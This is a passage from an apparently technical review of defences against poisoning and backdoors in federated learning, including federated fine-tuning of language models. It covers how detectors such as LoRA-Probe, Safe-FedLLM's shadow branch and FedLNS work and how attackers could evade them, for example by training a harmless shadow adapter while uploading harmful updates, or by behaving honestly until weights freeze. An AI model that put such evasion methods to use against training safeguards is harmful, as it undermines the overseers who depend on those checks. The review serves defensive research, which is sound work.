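A client's contribution is its Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in $U$ when the client joins a group, taken over all orders in which clients could join. Che and colleagues derive a formula that avoids trying every order. The merge gives no weight to clients with negative or negligible contributions and adjusts the weights of the others using a running average of past contributions.

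Loss weighting enlarges the vectors a high-loss client sends, which also increases that client's influence on $\alpha$. The method therefore works only if the enlarged malicious vectors disagree with the average, even though they contribute to it.

### Results of the combined defence

These are the averages for CIFAR-10 over rounds 21 to 50, in percent, ordered by attack success. FedMedian merges each parameter separately by taking the median, and Trimmed Mean does so by taking an average without the extremes.

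| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on attacked class | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure-CHG | 18.84 | 49.87 | 60.50 |
| Krum with the score | 20.82 | 48.20 | 61.25 |
| Early filters only | 33.06 | 35.79 | 61.29 |
| FedMedian | 34.82 | 28.03 | 60.45 |
| Trimmed Mean | 37.80 | 31.28 | 62.35 |
| MultiKrum | 41.97 | 27.56 | 61.14 |
| None (federated averaging) | 47.12 | 19.52 | 60.45 |
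| FLTrust | 50.84 | 19.91 | 62.40 |
| Loss-weighted score only | 67.31 | 0.01 | 52.62 |

Secure-CHG had by far the lowest attack success among the complete defences, apart from the version that pairs the contribution score with Krum. But the score on its own did worse than no defence. Che and colleagues explain that malicious clients gained high contribution scores in the early rounds, before anything held them back. The score therefore cannot replace statistical screening, and its performance in later rounds depends on good screening in the early ones.

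The pattern fits late-stage failure, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that two different defences catch more than either does alone, whatever the stage of training. Keeping the filters running alongside the score after the switch would help separate these explanations, as would starting the attack only in round 21. Che and colleagues describe an attacker who behaves honestly until the model converges, but they report no experiment with one.

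Results on other data vary. On MedMNIST, a collection of medical images, attack success was 8.88% with Secure-CHG and 9.47% with no defence, so the attack rarely worked even without a defence. On photographs of steel defects, it was 24.88% with Secure-CHG and 40.83% with no defence. MultiKrum did worse than no defence there, at 46.00%, and Krum combined with the score did worse still, at 53.89%. In a separate 80-round test with backdoors, attack success over the last 50 rounds averaged 9.38% with Secure-CHG, 20.27% with Trimmed Mean and 23.43% with no defence. These are all single figures without error bars or repeated runs.

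### Objections to using clients' losses

Clients report their own loss, and the server has no clean data to check it against. A client willing to poison the model may also misreport its loss. The server could check a reported last-layer gradient, at least roughly, against the last layer of the client's update, but it can't use the update to check the loss in a comparable way. The switching rule may have the same weakness, since a server without data presumably has to get the global loss from its clients too.

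Honest clients can also have high losses if the global model fits their data badly, as with a hospital that treats many rare diseases or a phone user who writes in a minority dialect. Che and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave calibrating hardness to future work. The problem would probably be worse with language models, because even a well-trained model has a higher loss on unpredictable text than on formulaic text. A client with harmful but formulaic conversations could have a lower loss than an honest client with poetry.

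The diagnosis and the remedy also make conflicting assumptions. Late-stage failure requires malicious updates to become as small as honest ones, while the score requires malicious losses to stay high. High loss usually produces large gradients. In the last layer, Che and colleagues' formula shows that the gradient is proportional to the gap between the predicted and the target probability. Both assumptions can hold in at least two cases, though neither describes a client that trains normally on dogs labelled as cats. First, gradients can cancel within a client's data. For example, if half of a set of identical images carry one label and half another, the best prediction is 50% for each, which leaves a loss of 0.69 per image and an average gradient of zero. Second, a malicious client can shorten its update, which also reduces its effect on the model.

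### Inserting and maintaining a backdoor

An earlier experiment suggests a better reason for the malicious signal to fade relative to the honest spread. Bilgin (2021), in *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning*, looked for the parameters in which a backdoor attempt is most visible. Ten clients trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 25 rounds, and malicious clients mislabelled a narrow group of images. The anomaly appeared in the biases of the final layer, the constants that the network adds to its score for each class. For a single output, the gradient of this bias is the average of

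$$(\hat{y} - y)\,g'(a)$$

over the training examples, where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, $y$ the label, and $g'(a)$ the slope of the output function. Wrong labels increase the error $\hat{y} - y$ directly. Gradients of other weights contain further factors that can obscure this effect.

When one client was malicious and a third of its data was mislabelled, the largest change in its final biases was clearly abnormal at first but indistinguishable from honest clients' changes after round 7. With two malicious clients, this happened at about round 5. Bilgin infers that updates look abnormal while attackers are inserting a backdoor, but not once they are only maintaining it. This is plausible because malicious gradients shrink once the global model has learned the harmful data. If so, a detector would be most likely to catch attackers in the early rounds.

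Other results from Bilgin complicate this explanation. In the run with one attacker, the backdoor's accuracy stayed very low even after the anomaly had disappeared, so the attacker had almost no backdoor to maintain. Bilgin attributes the fading partly to convergence and partly to the honest images in the attacker's batches, which contribute smaller errors as the model improves. When all of the attacker's data was malicious, the anomaly stayed almost constant for all 25 rounds, and the backdoor still failed.

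Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 produced a successful backdoor, but the malicious client's biases still jumped in most rounds. Bilgin argues that honest training partly erased the backdoor whenever the attacker's contribution fell, which raised the attacker's loss and made its next update abnormal again. Frequent repairs to a backdoor can therefore be visible. They should be hardest to see when honest clients' data rarely conflict with the backdoor, because honest training then removes little of it.

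A LoRA detector could not use the same feature, since a standard adapter leaves any biases in the final layer unchanged. But the difference between inserting a backdoor and maintaining one could matter for adapters too.

### Two older detectors trained before the run

Training a detector in advance and applying it to later rounds is older than LoRA-Probe. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. They trained it on client updates that the server had accumulated before detection began. An update unlike the training examples should have a large reconstruction error $E_k$, from which they computed an anomaly score:

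$$A_k = \frac{1 + E_k}{1 + \min_j E_j}$$

In one version, the server rejected clients whose score was above the round's average. The autoencoder stayed fixed but the threshold moved, so drift that raised every client's error equally would not have made the server reject everyone. But some client is always above the average unless all scores are equal, so the server rejects someone even in a round without attackers.

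In the other version, the server weighted each client by its number of training examples divided by $A_k^2$. Small updates can weaken this defence. If the errors are 1 for honest clients and 9 for a malicious one, the malicious client's score is 5 and its weight is 4% of that of an honest client with equally many examples. If all the errors are a hundred times smaller, the score is 1.08 and the weight rises to 86%. This happens because the constant 1 in the formula sets an absolute scale, which Krum's ranking doesn't have.

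Li and colleagues tested the autoencoder on handwritten characters from 3,500 writers, treating each writer as a client. The server sampled 20 clients per round, 30% of them abnormal. The threshold version achieved almost the same model accuracy as federated averaging without attackers. But these attackers reversed their updates, added noise or trained to increase the loss, which are much cruder attacks than training normally on harmful data. Li and colleagues report the global model's accuracy during training but no detection rates by round.

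The 2021 study by Ma and colleagues that supplied the bound on gradient differences also proposes DeepSA, a neural network detector. The server trains it before the run on normal model parameters, obtained from clients or a public dataset. During the run, it receives each client's current parameters and those from several earlier rounds. Its weights are fixed, but with this history as input it can learn to recognize a break in a client's usual sequence.

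In DeepSA's tests, 50 clients with identically distributed data trained small networks, and the unreliable clients rescaled their parameters and added random noise. The detector identified every unreliable client when the noise had a standard deviation above 0.22, but its detection rate fell when the noise was smaller or more clients were unreliable. Ma and colleagues report these rates by noise level and by the share of unreliable clients, but not by round. A decline like the one in LoRA-Probe's precision could therefore have occurred in either of these older detectors without appearing in the published results.

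## Trials of freezing early verdicts and of holding the inputs constant

A server can respond to update drift without changing its classifier, either by freezing its verdicts before the classifier becomes unreliable or by having clients produce inputs that change less from round to round. Tao and colleagues tried both with LoRA-Probe. Freezing verdicts gave mixed results, while the second approach, which uses a shadow branch, often kept the final model about as safe as if every client had been honest. Neither test isolates the effect of drift. Another option is to keep the LoRA matrix $A$ fixed during training, an idea from privacy research that nobody appears to have tested with a detector.

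### From verdicts to weights

Safe-FedLLM does not simply reject a suspicious client. It gives each sampled client a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and merges the updates in proportion:

$$W^{(t+1)} = W^{(t)} + \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{n_i w_i}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j w_j}\, \Delta_i^{(t)}$$

Only the relative weights matter here, so three clients with weights of 0.3 have the same influence as three with weights of 1. The server skips a round if the average weight is below 0.2, to avoid merging a round full of attackers at full strength.

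The step-level defence counts how many of a client's ten local snapshots the probe passes ($b_i$) and how many it flags ($m_i$). It adds these to two running totals, which it first multiplies by 0.95 so that older evidence gradually counts for less:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow 0.95\,\alpha_i + b_i, \qquad \beta_i \leftarrow 0.95\,\beta_i + m_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \beta_i}$$

If the probe flags one snapshot in ten every time, the client's weight approaches 0.9. If it flags all ten, the weight approaches zero.

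The client-level defence uses the probe's score $s$ for the finished update. It turns the score into a weight of $1 - g(s)$ and averages this over all the rounds the client has joined, where

$$g(s) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12\,\sigma\big(10(s - 0.4)\big) & s \le 0.8 \\[2pt] \tfrac12\big[1 + \sigma\big(10(s - 0.9)\big)\big] & s > 0.8 \end{cases}$$

A score of 0 gives a weight of 0.99, a score of 0.8 gives 0.51, a score of 0.9 gives 0.25, and even a score of 1 gives 0.13. In a round with two clearly honest clients, a malicious client with a score of 1 would still supply about 6% of the merged update, compared with 33% under plain averaging.

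The skipping rule also fails if all three sampled clients are malicious and each has an average weight of 0.25. The server does not skip the round, and dividing by the sum of the weights restores their full influence. Such a round occurs about once in 120 when three of ten clients are malicious, and once in 12 when five are.

### Freezing the weights after 20 rounds

For both of these defences, Tao and colleagues let the weights change for the first 20 rounds and then fix them:

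$$w_i^{(t)} = w_i^{(20)} \quad \text{for } t > 20$$

LoRA-Probe's training data came from the first ten rounds of a simulation, so the server stops using new verdicts about ten rounds after that period. Later drift then cannot change a client's weight. The drawback is that the server now judges clients instead of updates, which assumes that a client's early behaviour predicts its later behaviour.

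Freezing verdicts at round 20 works only if the clients have participated by then. When the server samples three of ten clients per round, the chance that a given client never appears in 20 rounds is $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.08%, and the average client appears six times. In a federation of 1,000 clients with ten sampled per round, that chance is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. After the freeze, roughly eight of the ten clients in each round would have no record.

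Tao and colleagues do not specify a weight for clients without a record. The client-level formula would have to average over zero rounds, and the step-level formula returns whatever ratio the running totals started with. Suppose that ratio is 0.5, 30% of the 1,000 clients are malicious, and every client seen by round 20 is weighted correctly, with 0 for malicious clients and 1 for honest ones. The malicious clients' influence falls only from 30% to about 23%. A default weight of 0 would exclude the remaining malicious clients, but it would also exclude the honest clients without a record, who make up 82% of all honest clients.

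Waiting longer would not solve the problem, because the server would need about 710 rounds to reduce the chance of missing a client to 0.08%, as in the small federation, and the probe would have to stay reliable throughout. Scheduling every client once in the early rounds would be more practical. For 1,000 clients, this means 50 per round for 20 rounds. Clients that join later would still need a verdict from a probe that may be out of date.

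If weights are frozen at round 20, a client that changes its behaviour afterwards keeps its old weight. In Tao and colleagues' federation, an attacker could send six honest updates on average and then 24 harmful ones at nearly full weight. The same could happen if an intruder took over an honest client halfway through the run. An honest client wrongly given a low weight in round 20 also can't raise it later.

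The experiments tested none of these cases. The malicious clients held harmful data from the start, and the federation was small enough that nearly all clients took part early on, so the conditions were close to ideal for freezing. Tao and colleagues report no safety scores for the same defences without the freeze, or with a freeze after 10 or 50 rounds, so the benefit of freezing itself is unknown.

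### The shadow branch

The shadow branch lets the server keep making new verdicts for the whole run. Each sampled client trains two adapters on its data. It uploads the ordinary adapter for merging and trains the shadow adapter only to produce updates for the probe. The server never merges the shadow adapter, and the client never replaces it with the global adapter. Tao and colleagues also keep the shadow adapter's learning rate constant.

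If the probe flags a share $\rho_i$ of the ten shadow snapshots, the client's weight for the round is

$$w_i = (1 - \rho_i)^7$$

This rule is harsh. One flagged snapshot reduces the weight to 0.48, two reduce it to 0.21, and five reduce it to less than 0.01. The rule suits a detector with almost no false alarms, which Tao and colleagues report, although their figures probably cover only the first 20 rounds. Because the weight depends only on the current round, a client that first appears or first uses harmful data in round 60 receives a new verdict then.

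Separating the branch from the global model removes several causes of drift. The merged $A$ no longer affects the probe's inputs, and neither do errors from averaging $A$ and $B$ separately. Harmful updates that get into the global model also don't shrink the next malicious client's shadow gradients.

What remains depends on whether a client resets the branch at the start of each round or continues from where it stopped. Tao and colleagues call the branch both "fixed" and "client-maintained", but don't state which of these it does. An operator would need to settle this before copying the method, because the two versions behave quite differently.

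If the client resets the branch, every round starts from the same adapter, base model and learning rate. If the client's data also stay the same, the shadow updates differ only through random batches and do not drift. Repeating the test would then add little information. The server could run it when a client joins and only occasionally afterward, to check for new data, which would avoid most of the work of testing every round.

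If the client continues training the same branch, the branch drifts on its own. By round 100 its errors on the client's examples have probably shrunk, and its $A$ may have moved noticeably. Clients' branches would also grow apart, because the server never averages them. A branch would probably drift more slowly than the global model, since it changes only when its client takes part and the global model changes in every round, so using a branch would reduce drift but not eliminate it.

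### Safety of the final models

The table shows Tao and colleagues' results for BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat, measured by the pattern-matching safety score. Three of the ten clients were malicious in every row except the first. DnC and FLAME are existing defences that compare the clients in a round with one another.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, all clients honest | 90.77 | 97.69 |
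| None | 51.73 | 60.77 |
| MultiKrum | 60.19 | 72.88 |
| FLAME | 52.50 | 77.88 |
| DnC | 60.00 | 80.58 |
| Step-level, frozen | 88.85 | 70.38 |
| Client-level, frozen | 84.42 | 69.04 |
| Shadow branch | 91.92 | 97.88 |

On Llama, all three versions of Safe-FedLLM worked well. The attack lowered safety by 39 points. The step-level defence recovered 95% of that loss, the client-level defence 84%, and the shadow branch slightly more than 100%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 520 prompts, which would put the shadow branch six prompts ahead of the all-honest model and 16 ahead of the step-level defence. A second training run could easily change the 16-prompt lead.

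The frozen defences did much worse on Qwen, recovering only about a quarter of the lost safety. Four of the seven existing defences that Tao and colleagues tested beat both. Drift after round 20 can't have changed the frozen weights, so they must already have been inadequate by then. Tao and colleagues give no detection rates for Qwen that would show whether the probe missed attacks or the weighting formulas were too lenient.

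The choice of data also made a large difference. With MaliciousGen and WildChat, the frozen defences scored 97.69 and 97.31 on Qwen, almost the same as the shadow branch. With BeaverTails and WildChat on Llama, the shadow branch scored 79.42, slightly below the step-level defence (80.58) and the client-level defence (82.12). The shadow branch is therefore the most consistent of the three on Qwen but has no general advantage on Llama.

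Besides their exposure to drift, the frozen and shadow defences use different formulas for the weights, and the shadow branch may already give better verdicts in the first 20 rounds. Comparing the two therefore does not measure resistance to drift. The shadow branch's own score is better evidence of resistance, because the branch's weights depend on new verdicts throughout the run. If the branch had missed many attacks in later rounds, the final model would probably have been less safe.

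A safe final model does not rule out false alarms. If the probe flagged three of ten snapshots for every client, all weights would be 0.08 and the server would skip the round. If this happened in every round from round 30 onward, the model would stay as it was in round 30, and it might still be safe. Tao and colleagues don't report how many rounds the server skipped. On Qwen, the usefulness score was 5.17 with the shadow branch and 5.14 with only honest clients. Without a score for the model before fine-tuning, we can't tell how much the later rounds contributed.

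One result is less favourable to the shadow branch. On Llama with BeaverTails and WildChat, the safety judge's score was 41.54 when half the clients were malicious, compared with 53.85 when all were honest. Yet the published detection figures for this setting show no false alarms and a true positive rate of 99.35%. Missed attacks after round 20 could explain the lower score. So could having half as many honest clients, since a model trained on five clients' conversations may differ from one trained on ten.

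### Memory, time and bandwidth

The shadow branch doubles the number of trainable parameters from 3.41 to 6.82 million. Tao and colleagues report that GPU memory also doubles, from 20.62 to 41.24 GB. The extra parameters can't account for this increase, because 3.41 million parameters, with their gradients and Adam's averages, need only about 55 MB even at full precision. The exact doubling suggests that two copies of the base model ran side by side.

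Training took 2 hours and 40 minutes with any of the three defences and 2 hours and 35 minutes without one, an increase of 3.2%. For the shadow branch, the increase is this small only if both adapters train in parallel. A client with less memory could train them one after the other on a single copy of the model, but training would take roughly twice as long. Running the test only when a client joins would avoid most of this extra time, if the reset version of the branch is the one that works.

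The bandwidth overhead is smaller. The ten shadow snapshots that the probe scores add about 12% to the upload for Llama, and the client doesn't have to upload the rest of the shadow adapter.

### Clients that train the two branches on different data

The most serious objection to the shadow branch is that the client computes it. A malicious client can train the ordinary adapter on harmful data and the shadow adapter on harmless conversations. The probe then passes every shadow snapshot, and the server merges the harmful update at full weight. The attacker needs only a small set of harmless conversations and doesn't have to know anything about the probe.

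The client-level defence does not have this weakness because it scores the update that the server merges. An attacker can fool it only by changing that update, which may also weaken the attack. The shadow branch does not score the merged update, so it cannot detect a client that trains honestly and then alters its ordinary update before uploading it, for example by reversing its sign.

The server could compare the two branches' updates in the first round. They should be nearly identical if both branches start from the same adapter and use the same batches and learning rate. From the second round onward, the branches start from different models, so even an honest client's updates would differ. The server would have to decide how much difference to allow and adjust that limit as the global model moves away from the shadow branch. Secure hardware could certify that the client ran the right program,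 but it would also have to confirm that both branches read the same data.

The shadow branch is best suited to clients that run the official software on bad data. These include a company that doesn't know its records contain harmful text, and an attacker who can add examples to a phone's data but cannot modify the training program. Tao and colleagues' simulated attackers fit this description, since they followed the normal procedure in both branches.

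### Training with A frozen

A server could also make the ordinary updates more stable instead of adding a second adapter. *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed FFA-LoRA, in which $A$ keeps its random starting values $A_0$ and clients train only $B$. The method had three aims other than detection. Keeping $A$ the same for all clients makes the merge exact, and clients upload half as many parameters. It also removes the term $\xi_B \xi_A$, the product of the two matrices' noise, which appears when private training adds noise to both $A$ and $B$.

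For a detector like LoRA-Probe, freezing $A$ would keep the meaning of each entry of $B$ constant and remove the drift caused by inexact merges. For a fixed set of examples, any remaining drift in the probe's first-layer features could come only from the error signals. An attacker could also no longer act through $A$, where a probe that sees only $B$ cannot detect the attack.

How much drift this would remove depends on how far $A$ moves in ordinary training. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) proves that $A$ is almost frozen compared with $B$ when training uses plain gradient descent and starts with $B = 0$. A simplified case shows why. If $s = 1$ and the gradient $G$ stays constant, the changes after $T$ steps are approximately

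$$B_T \approx -\eta T\, G A_0^\top, \qquad A_T - A_0 \approx \tfrac12 \eta^2 T^2 A_0 G^\top G$$

The change in $A$ is tiny at first because it scales with the square of the small learning rate, but it also scales with the square of the number of steps. Ten times as many steps give ten times the change in $B$ and a hundred times the change in $A$, as long as the approximation holds. A federated run carries $B$ over from round to round, so the change in $A$ has time to become comparable to the change in $B$. Tao and colleagues also used a version of Adam, which the lemma doesn't cover. The lemma is a reason to expect a modest benefit from freezing $A$, but it doesn't rule out a large one.

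### The cost in capacity

*Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) shows what a frozen $A$ gives up. The rows of the learned change $sBA_0$ are always combinations of the rows of $A_0$. If the ideal change $\Delta W^*$ lies outside the set $S_0$ of matrices with this property, then for every possible $B$

$$\lVert sBA_0 - \Delta W^* \rVert \ge \text{dist}(\Delta W^*, S_0) > 0$$

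Training cannot close this gap, which can be very large. For example, if the ideal change responds to a single direction in a 4,096-dimensional input space and $A_0$ is random with rank 8, typically only about 4% of that direction's length lies in the space the adapter can use.

Performance can fall much less than the gap suggests, because a larger $B$ can compensate for a small overlap. If 4% of the direction is available, a $B$ about 23 times as large gives exactly the desired response to that input, though it also affects some other inputs. *SEQR* (2025), a study of how to choose among several adapters, cites Zhu and colleagues' theoretical result that an adapter with a frozen random $A$ should perform about as well as a fully trained one.

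Experiments suggest that the effect of freezing $A$ on accuracy depends on the size of the adapter. *Robust Federated Finetuning of Foundation Models via Alternating Minimization of LoRA* (2024) compares ordinary LoRA, FFA-LoRA and RoLoRA on five language-understanding tasks. With enough trainable parameters, all three reached similar best accuracy. With fewer, all three got worse, and FFA-LoRA was less robust than RoLoRA. An operator who can train enough parameters may therefore be able to freeze $A$ with little loss of accuracy.

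### Alternating between A and B

RoLoRA avoids the permanent restriction by training $B$ in one round and $A$ in the next. *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (2025) proves, for linear regression with rank-one adapters, that RoLoRA converges exponentially fast to the best solution, while FFA-LoRA's fixed $A$ limits its performance. The merge is still exact because all clients share one of the two matrices in every round.

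RoLoRA suits a fixed detector less well than FFA-LoRA does. $A$ changes between the rounds that train $B$, so the probe's inputs can still drift. The server would also need a second probe to score changes in $A$ during the rounds that train $A$, and that probe's inputs would drift as well. Without a second probe, attackers could do damage unobserved in half of the rounds.

No published experiment appears to have measured detection over many rounds with either method, so the benefit of freezing $A$ is a prediction from the gradient formulas. Repeating Tao and colleagues' hundred-round run with $A$ frozen and a probe trained on updates from the same kind of run would test this prediction. If precision fell as fast as before, changes in the error signals would be the likely cause, and freezing $A$ would not justify the loss of capacity. If precision stayed level, the server could keep using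 its original probe without asking clients to train a second adapter.

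## Trials of detectors whose reference moves with training

A server can let a detector's reference move with training by comparing each client's update with other clients' recent updates or with a forecast based on earlier rounds. Published tests of such detectors are mostly favourable, but they used small image classifiers or language models trained from scratch, and most report a single figure for the whole run. On LoRA updates, researchers appear to have tried only comparisons between clients in the same round, often with poor results. A moving reference can also follow an attacker who changes slowly.

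### A fixed encoder with a new threshold each round

The smallest change is to keep the detector fixed and recompute only its threshold. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* with a variational autoencoder, a variant of the network in their 2019 detector. The server trains the autoencoder on normal model weights before the run, then in each round excludes every client whose reconstruction error is above that round's average.

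The moving threshold adjusts to drift that raises all errors equally, but it can't compensate if the encoder no longer separates malicious updates from honest ones. Suppose honest clients' errors average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and malicious clients' errors are around 3. With 30% malicious clients, the threshold is 1.6, which separates the groups almost perfectly. If malicious errors fall to around 1.2, with the same spread as honest ones, the threshold is 1.06. The server then misses about a quarter of the malicious clients and excludes 38% of the honest ones, for a precision of 46%.

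The autoencoder's training data may protect it from drift as much as the threshold does. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary model centrally on each dataset's test data and saved its weights after every step, so the autoencoder's examples came from a whole training run, while LoRA-Probe's came from ten early rounds.

The tests used 100 clients per round on handwritten digits, handwritten characters and the sentiment of tweets. Between 20 and 50 of the clients reversed their updates, added noise or inserted a backdoor. The F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, was at least 0.97 for reversed and noisy updates. For backdoors it was 1.00 on digits, 0.93 on tweets and 0.87 on characters. With 30 attackers, a score of 0.87 could mean that the detector caught all of them but wrongly excluded nine of the 70 honest clients, or that it missed seven attackers and raised no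 false alarms. Each dataset and attack has only one score, so the results don't show whether detection changed during training.

*FLDetector* later retested the autoencoder and got much worse results. Although the autoencoder could learn from all of the clients' own training data, it missed 99% of the malicious clients in one test on handwritten characters. In one test on CIFAR-10, it flagged every client, honest or malicious. A threshold at the average error can't flag every client in a single round, because at least one client's error is always at or below the average. The retest therefore probably used another threshold or combined flags from several rounds. Its results are evidence that the autoencoder is fragile, but not that the moving threshold fails.

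### A bank of each client's latest signature

If a server compares clients only with others in the same round, its judgments depend on which clients it drew. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) widens the comparison by storing recent information about every client, including those absent from the round. It stores only the changes to the normalization layers, which rescale (and in some models also shift) the features at many points in a transformer. These changes take little space because a normalization layer for 256 features has at most 512 trainable parameters.

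In each round, FedLNS works as follows:

1. The server sends out the global model, and the sampled clients train all its parameters and return their models.
2. For each client, the server computes the change in the normalization parameters relative to the current global model. This is the client's signature $s_i$.
3. The server puts the signature in a bank, where it replaces the client's previous entry. Absent clients keep their old entries.
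4. If the bank contains fewer than 100 clients, the round ends and the global model stays unchanged.
5. Otherwise, the server computes two values for every normalization parameter over the whole bank. One is the median $m$, and the other is the median absolute deviation $d$, which is the typical distance of an entry from that median.
6. It uses them to standardize each current signature and gives the client a deviation score $\delta_i$.
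7. It fits two statistical models to the standardized signatures, one with a single group of clients and one with two. A standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters decides between them.
8. If one group fits better, the server keeps every client. If two groups fit better, it keeps the one with the lower median deviation score.
9. It merges the remaining full updates by the usual weighted average.

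The standardized signature and the deviation score are

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - m}{d}, \qquad \delta_i = \text{median of } |z_i| \text{ over all normalization parameters}$$

No step requires labelled attacks, clean server data or an estimate of how many clients are malicious.

The bank helps in rounds that happen to include many attackers. If 40% of 200 clients are malicious and the server draws 20, attackers make up at least half of the sample in almost a quarter of rounds. FedLNS can still keep the honest group in those rounds because it selects the group closer to the bank's median rather than the larger one.

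### Results with 200 clients

Li and colleagues trained small GPT-style, BERT-style and LLaMA-style language models for 200 rounds, with 20 of 200 clients taking part in each round and three random seeds. Malicious clients left their input text unchanged but substituted a random token for each token the model was meant to predict. The table gives perplexity, which falls as a model assigns higher probability to the correct tokens, so lower values are better. "Mixed" means each client's text came from all over the corpus, and "local" means it came from two short stretches of it.

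| Model and data | Plain averaging, 40% malicious | MultiKrum, 40% malicious | FedLNS, 40% malicious | FedLNS, none malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, mixed | 1,591 | 1,450 | 1,282 | 1,247 |
| GPT-style, local | 1,596 | 1,580 | 1,287 | 1,226 |
| BERT-style, mixed | 795 | 726 | 698 | 664 |
| BERT-style, local | 732 | 804 | 658 | 644 |
| LLaMA-style, mixed | 287 | 229 | 217 | 213 |
| LLaMA-style, local | 289 | 233 | 220 | 216 |

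FedLNS had the lowest perplexity of the seven methods compared in all six settings. For the GPT-style model with mixed data, the attack raised perplexity under plain averaging by 348 points, and FedLNS prevented 89% of that rise. For the BERT-style model with local data, FedLNS's 74-point advantage over plain averaging is less certain because the standard deviations between seeds were 92 and 83.

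The MultiKrum baseline also has a problem in that setting. Without attackers, it kept all 20 updates, so it should have matched plain averaging, but its perplexity was 691, compared with 576. Something other than screening, perhaps the way the server weighted the clients, must have raised its perplexity.

These results contain little information about late rounds. For each run, Li and colleagues report the saved model with the lowest test loss. If screening broke down in round 150 and the model got worse from then on, the reported model would predate the breakdown. They give no detection rates in the main comparison, either by round or overall. The models had also learned little by the end, since a perplexity of 1,250 corresponds to a choice between 1,250 equally likely tokens. An adapter for a capable language model is instead added to a model that already predicts text well.

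Another of their experiments covers specific rounds, but only early ones. They compared a server that starts screening immediately with one that first waits until the bank has 150 clients, which takes 13 or 14 rounds. Over the first ten rounds of merging, with 40% malicious clients and mixed data, waiting lowered the best perplexity by 11% for the GPT-style model, 32% for the BERT-style model and 75% for the LLaMA-style model. The comparison is fair in that the global model doesn't change while the server waits, so both versions get the same ten rounds of merging. The result is good evidence that drawing the reference from more clients helps, but not that a reference still works once it is old.

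FedLNS would not work on ordinary LoRA updates without modification, because LoRA normally leaves the normalization layers frozen and every signature would be zero. An operator could make those layers trainable, or fill the bank with changes in $B$ instead.

### The age of the bank's entries

The bank follows the global model with a delay. If the server samples a share $q$ of clients each round, then once all clients have taken part, the average age of an entry is

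$$\frac{1-q}{q}$$

rounds, counting a signature from the current round as zero rounds old. In the FedLNS experiments $q$ was 0.1, so the average age was nine rounds. The median age was six, and about 11% of entries were more than 20 rounds old. If a server sampled 1,000 of a million phones, the average age would eventually reach 999 rounds.

No signature in the bank is out of date when screening begins. The global model stays unchanged until the bank has 100 clients, in about round 7, so every signature up to then comes from the same starting model. A signature's age matters only after the server starts merging updates.

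Old entries in the bank affect which of the two groups the server keeps more than how it forms them. The server subtracts the same medians from all current signatures and divides by the same deviations, which hardly changes how distinct the groups are. But it then keeps the group closer to the bank's median, which describes updates from several rounds ago. Suppose the honest value of a parameter rises by 0.1 per round. If the bank's entries have a median age of six rounds, current honest clients are about 0.6 above the bank's median. Malicious clients whose value is 0.5 lower than the honest one are only about 0.1 above it, so on this parameter they look more normal than the honest clients.

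A deviation score is a median over thousands of parameters, so this would have to happen for many of them for the server to keep the wrong group. Random target tokens are unlikely to produce such a pattern. The pattern is more plausible if honest updates shrink as the model learns while malicious ones stay as large as honest updates used to be.

The theory in *FedLNS* does not cover the age of entries. It bounds the probability that malicious clients make up at least half of the bank. With $N$ clients in the bank and a malicious share $\alpha$ below one half, this probability is at most

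$$\exp\!\big(-2N(\tfrac12 - \alpha)^2\big)$$

For 100 clients and a malicious share of 40%, the bound is about 14%, although the exact probability is about 0.3%. The calculation treats a signature from 50 rounds ago the same as a current one. A second theorem bounds the harm to training in terms of the screening error, but Li and colleagues note that this theorem doesn't guarantee a small error in every round.

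Malicious clients can also shift the bank's median when most entries are honest, because the bank keeps the signatures of clients that the server has rejected. If 40% of entries are malicious and all lie on the same side of the honest ones, the median is at the 83rd percentile of honest values, about one standard deviation from their centre.

An easier option for attackers who know the method is to corrupt the rest of the model and send ordinary changes in the normalization layers, much as a client could train a harmless shadow branch. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who imitate benign signatures, create false identities, or reset their own identities.

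### Predicting a client's next update

A forecast can account for the movement of the global model directly. *FLDetector* treats a client's update as the gradient $g_i$ of its loss and predicts the next one from the last:

$$\hat{g}_i^{(t)} = g_i^{(t-1)} + \hat{H}^{(t)}\big(W^{(t)} - W^{(t-1)}\big)$$

$\hat{H}^{(t)}$ is an estimate of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes with the parameters. The server computes it from the global model's changes over the previous ten rounds and uses the same estimate for all clients. The second term corrects for drift by predicting how an honest client's update should change when only the global model has changed.

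The correction can be exact in a model with one parameter $w$. Suppose the honest client's loss is $(w-3)^2$, so its gradient is $2(w-3)$ and its Hessian is 2. The global model moves from $w = 1$ to $w = 1.5$, so the correction is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ for every client. The table compares the honest client with one that reverses the sign of its gradient and one that trains normally on harmful data with loss $(w-10)^2$.

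| Client | Sent at $w=1$ | Predicted at $w=1.5$ | Sent at $w=1.5$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −4 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Reverses the sign | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Trains normally on harmful data | −18 | −17 | −17 | 0 |

The forecast exposes a client that reverses its gradient but not one that trains on harmful data, because the latter is as consistent as an honest client. This is a serious limitation for federated fine-tuning, since the attackers in Tao and colleagues' Safe-FedLLM experiments all trained normally on harmful conversations. In practice, the loss may have a different curvature on harmful data than on honest data, which would cause some prediction error, but an honest client's unusual data may have the same effect.

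The server divides each client's prediction error by the sum over all clients, then averages the result over ten rounds to get a suspicion score. If drift multiplies every client's error by the same factor, the scores don't change. The server then uses a clustering method to check whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, it removes the clients with the higher scores and restarts training.

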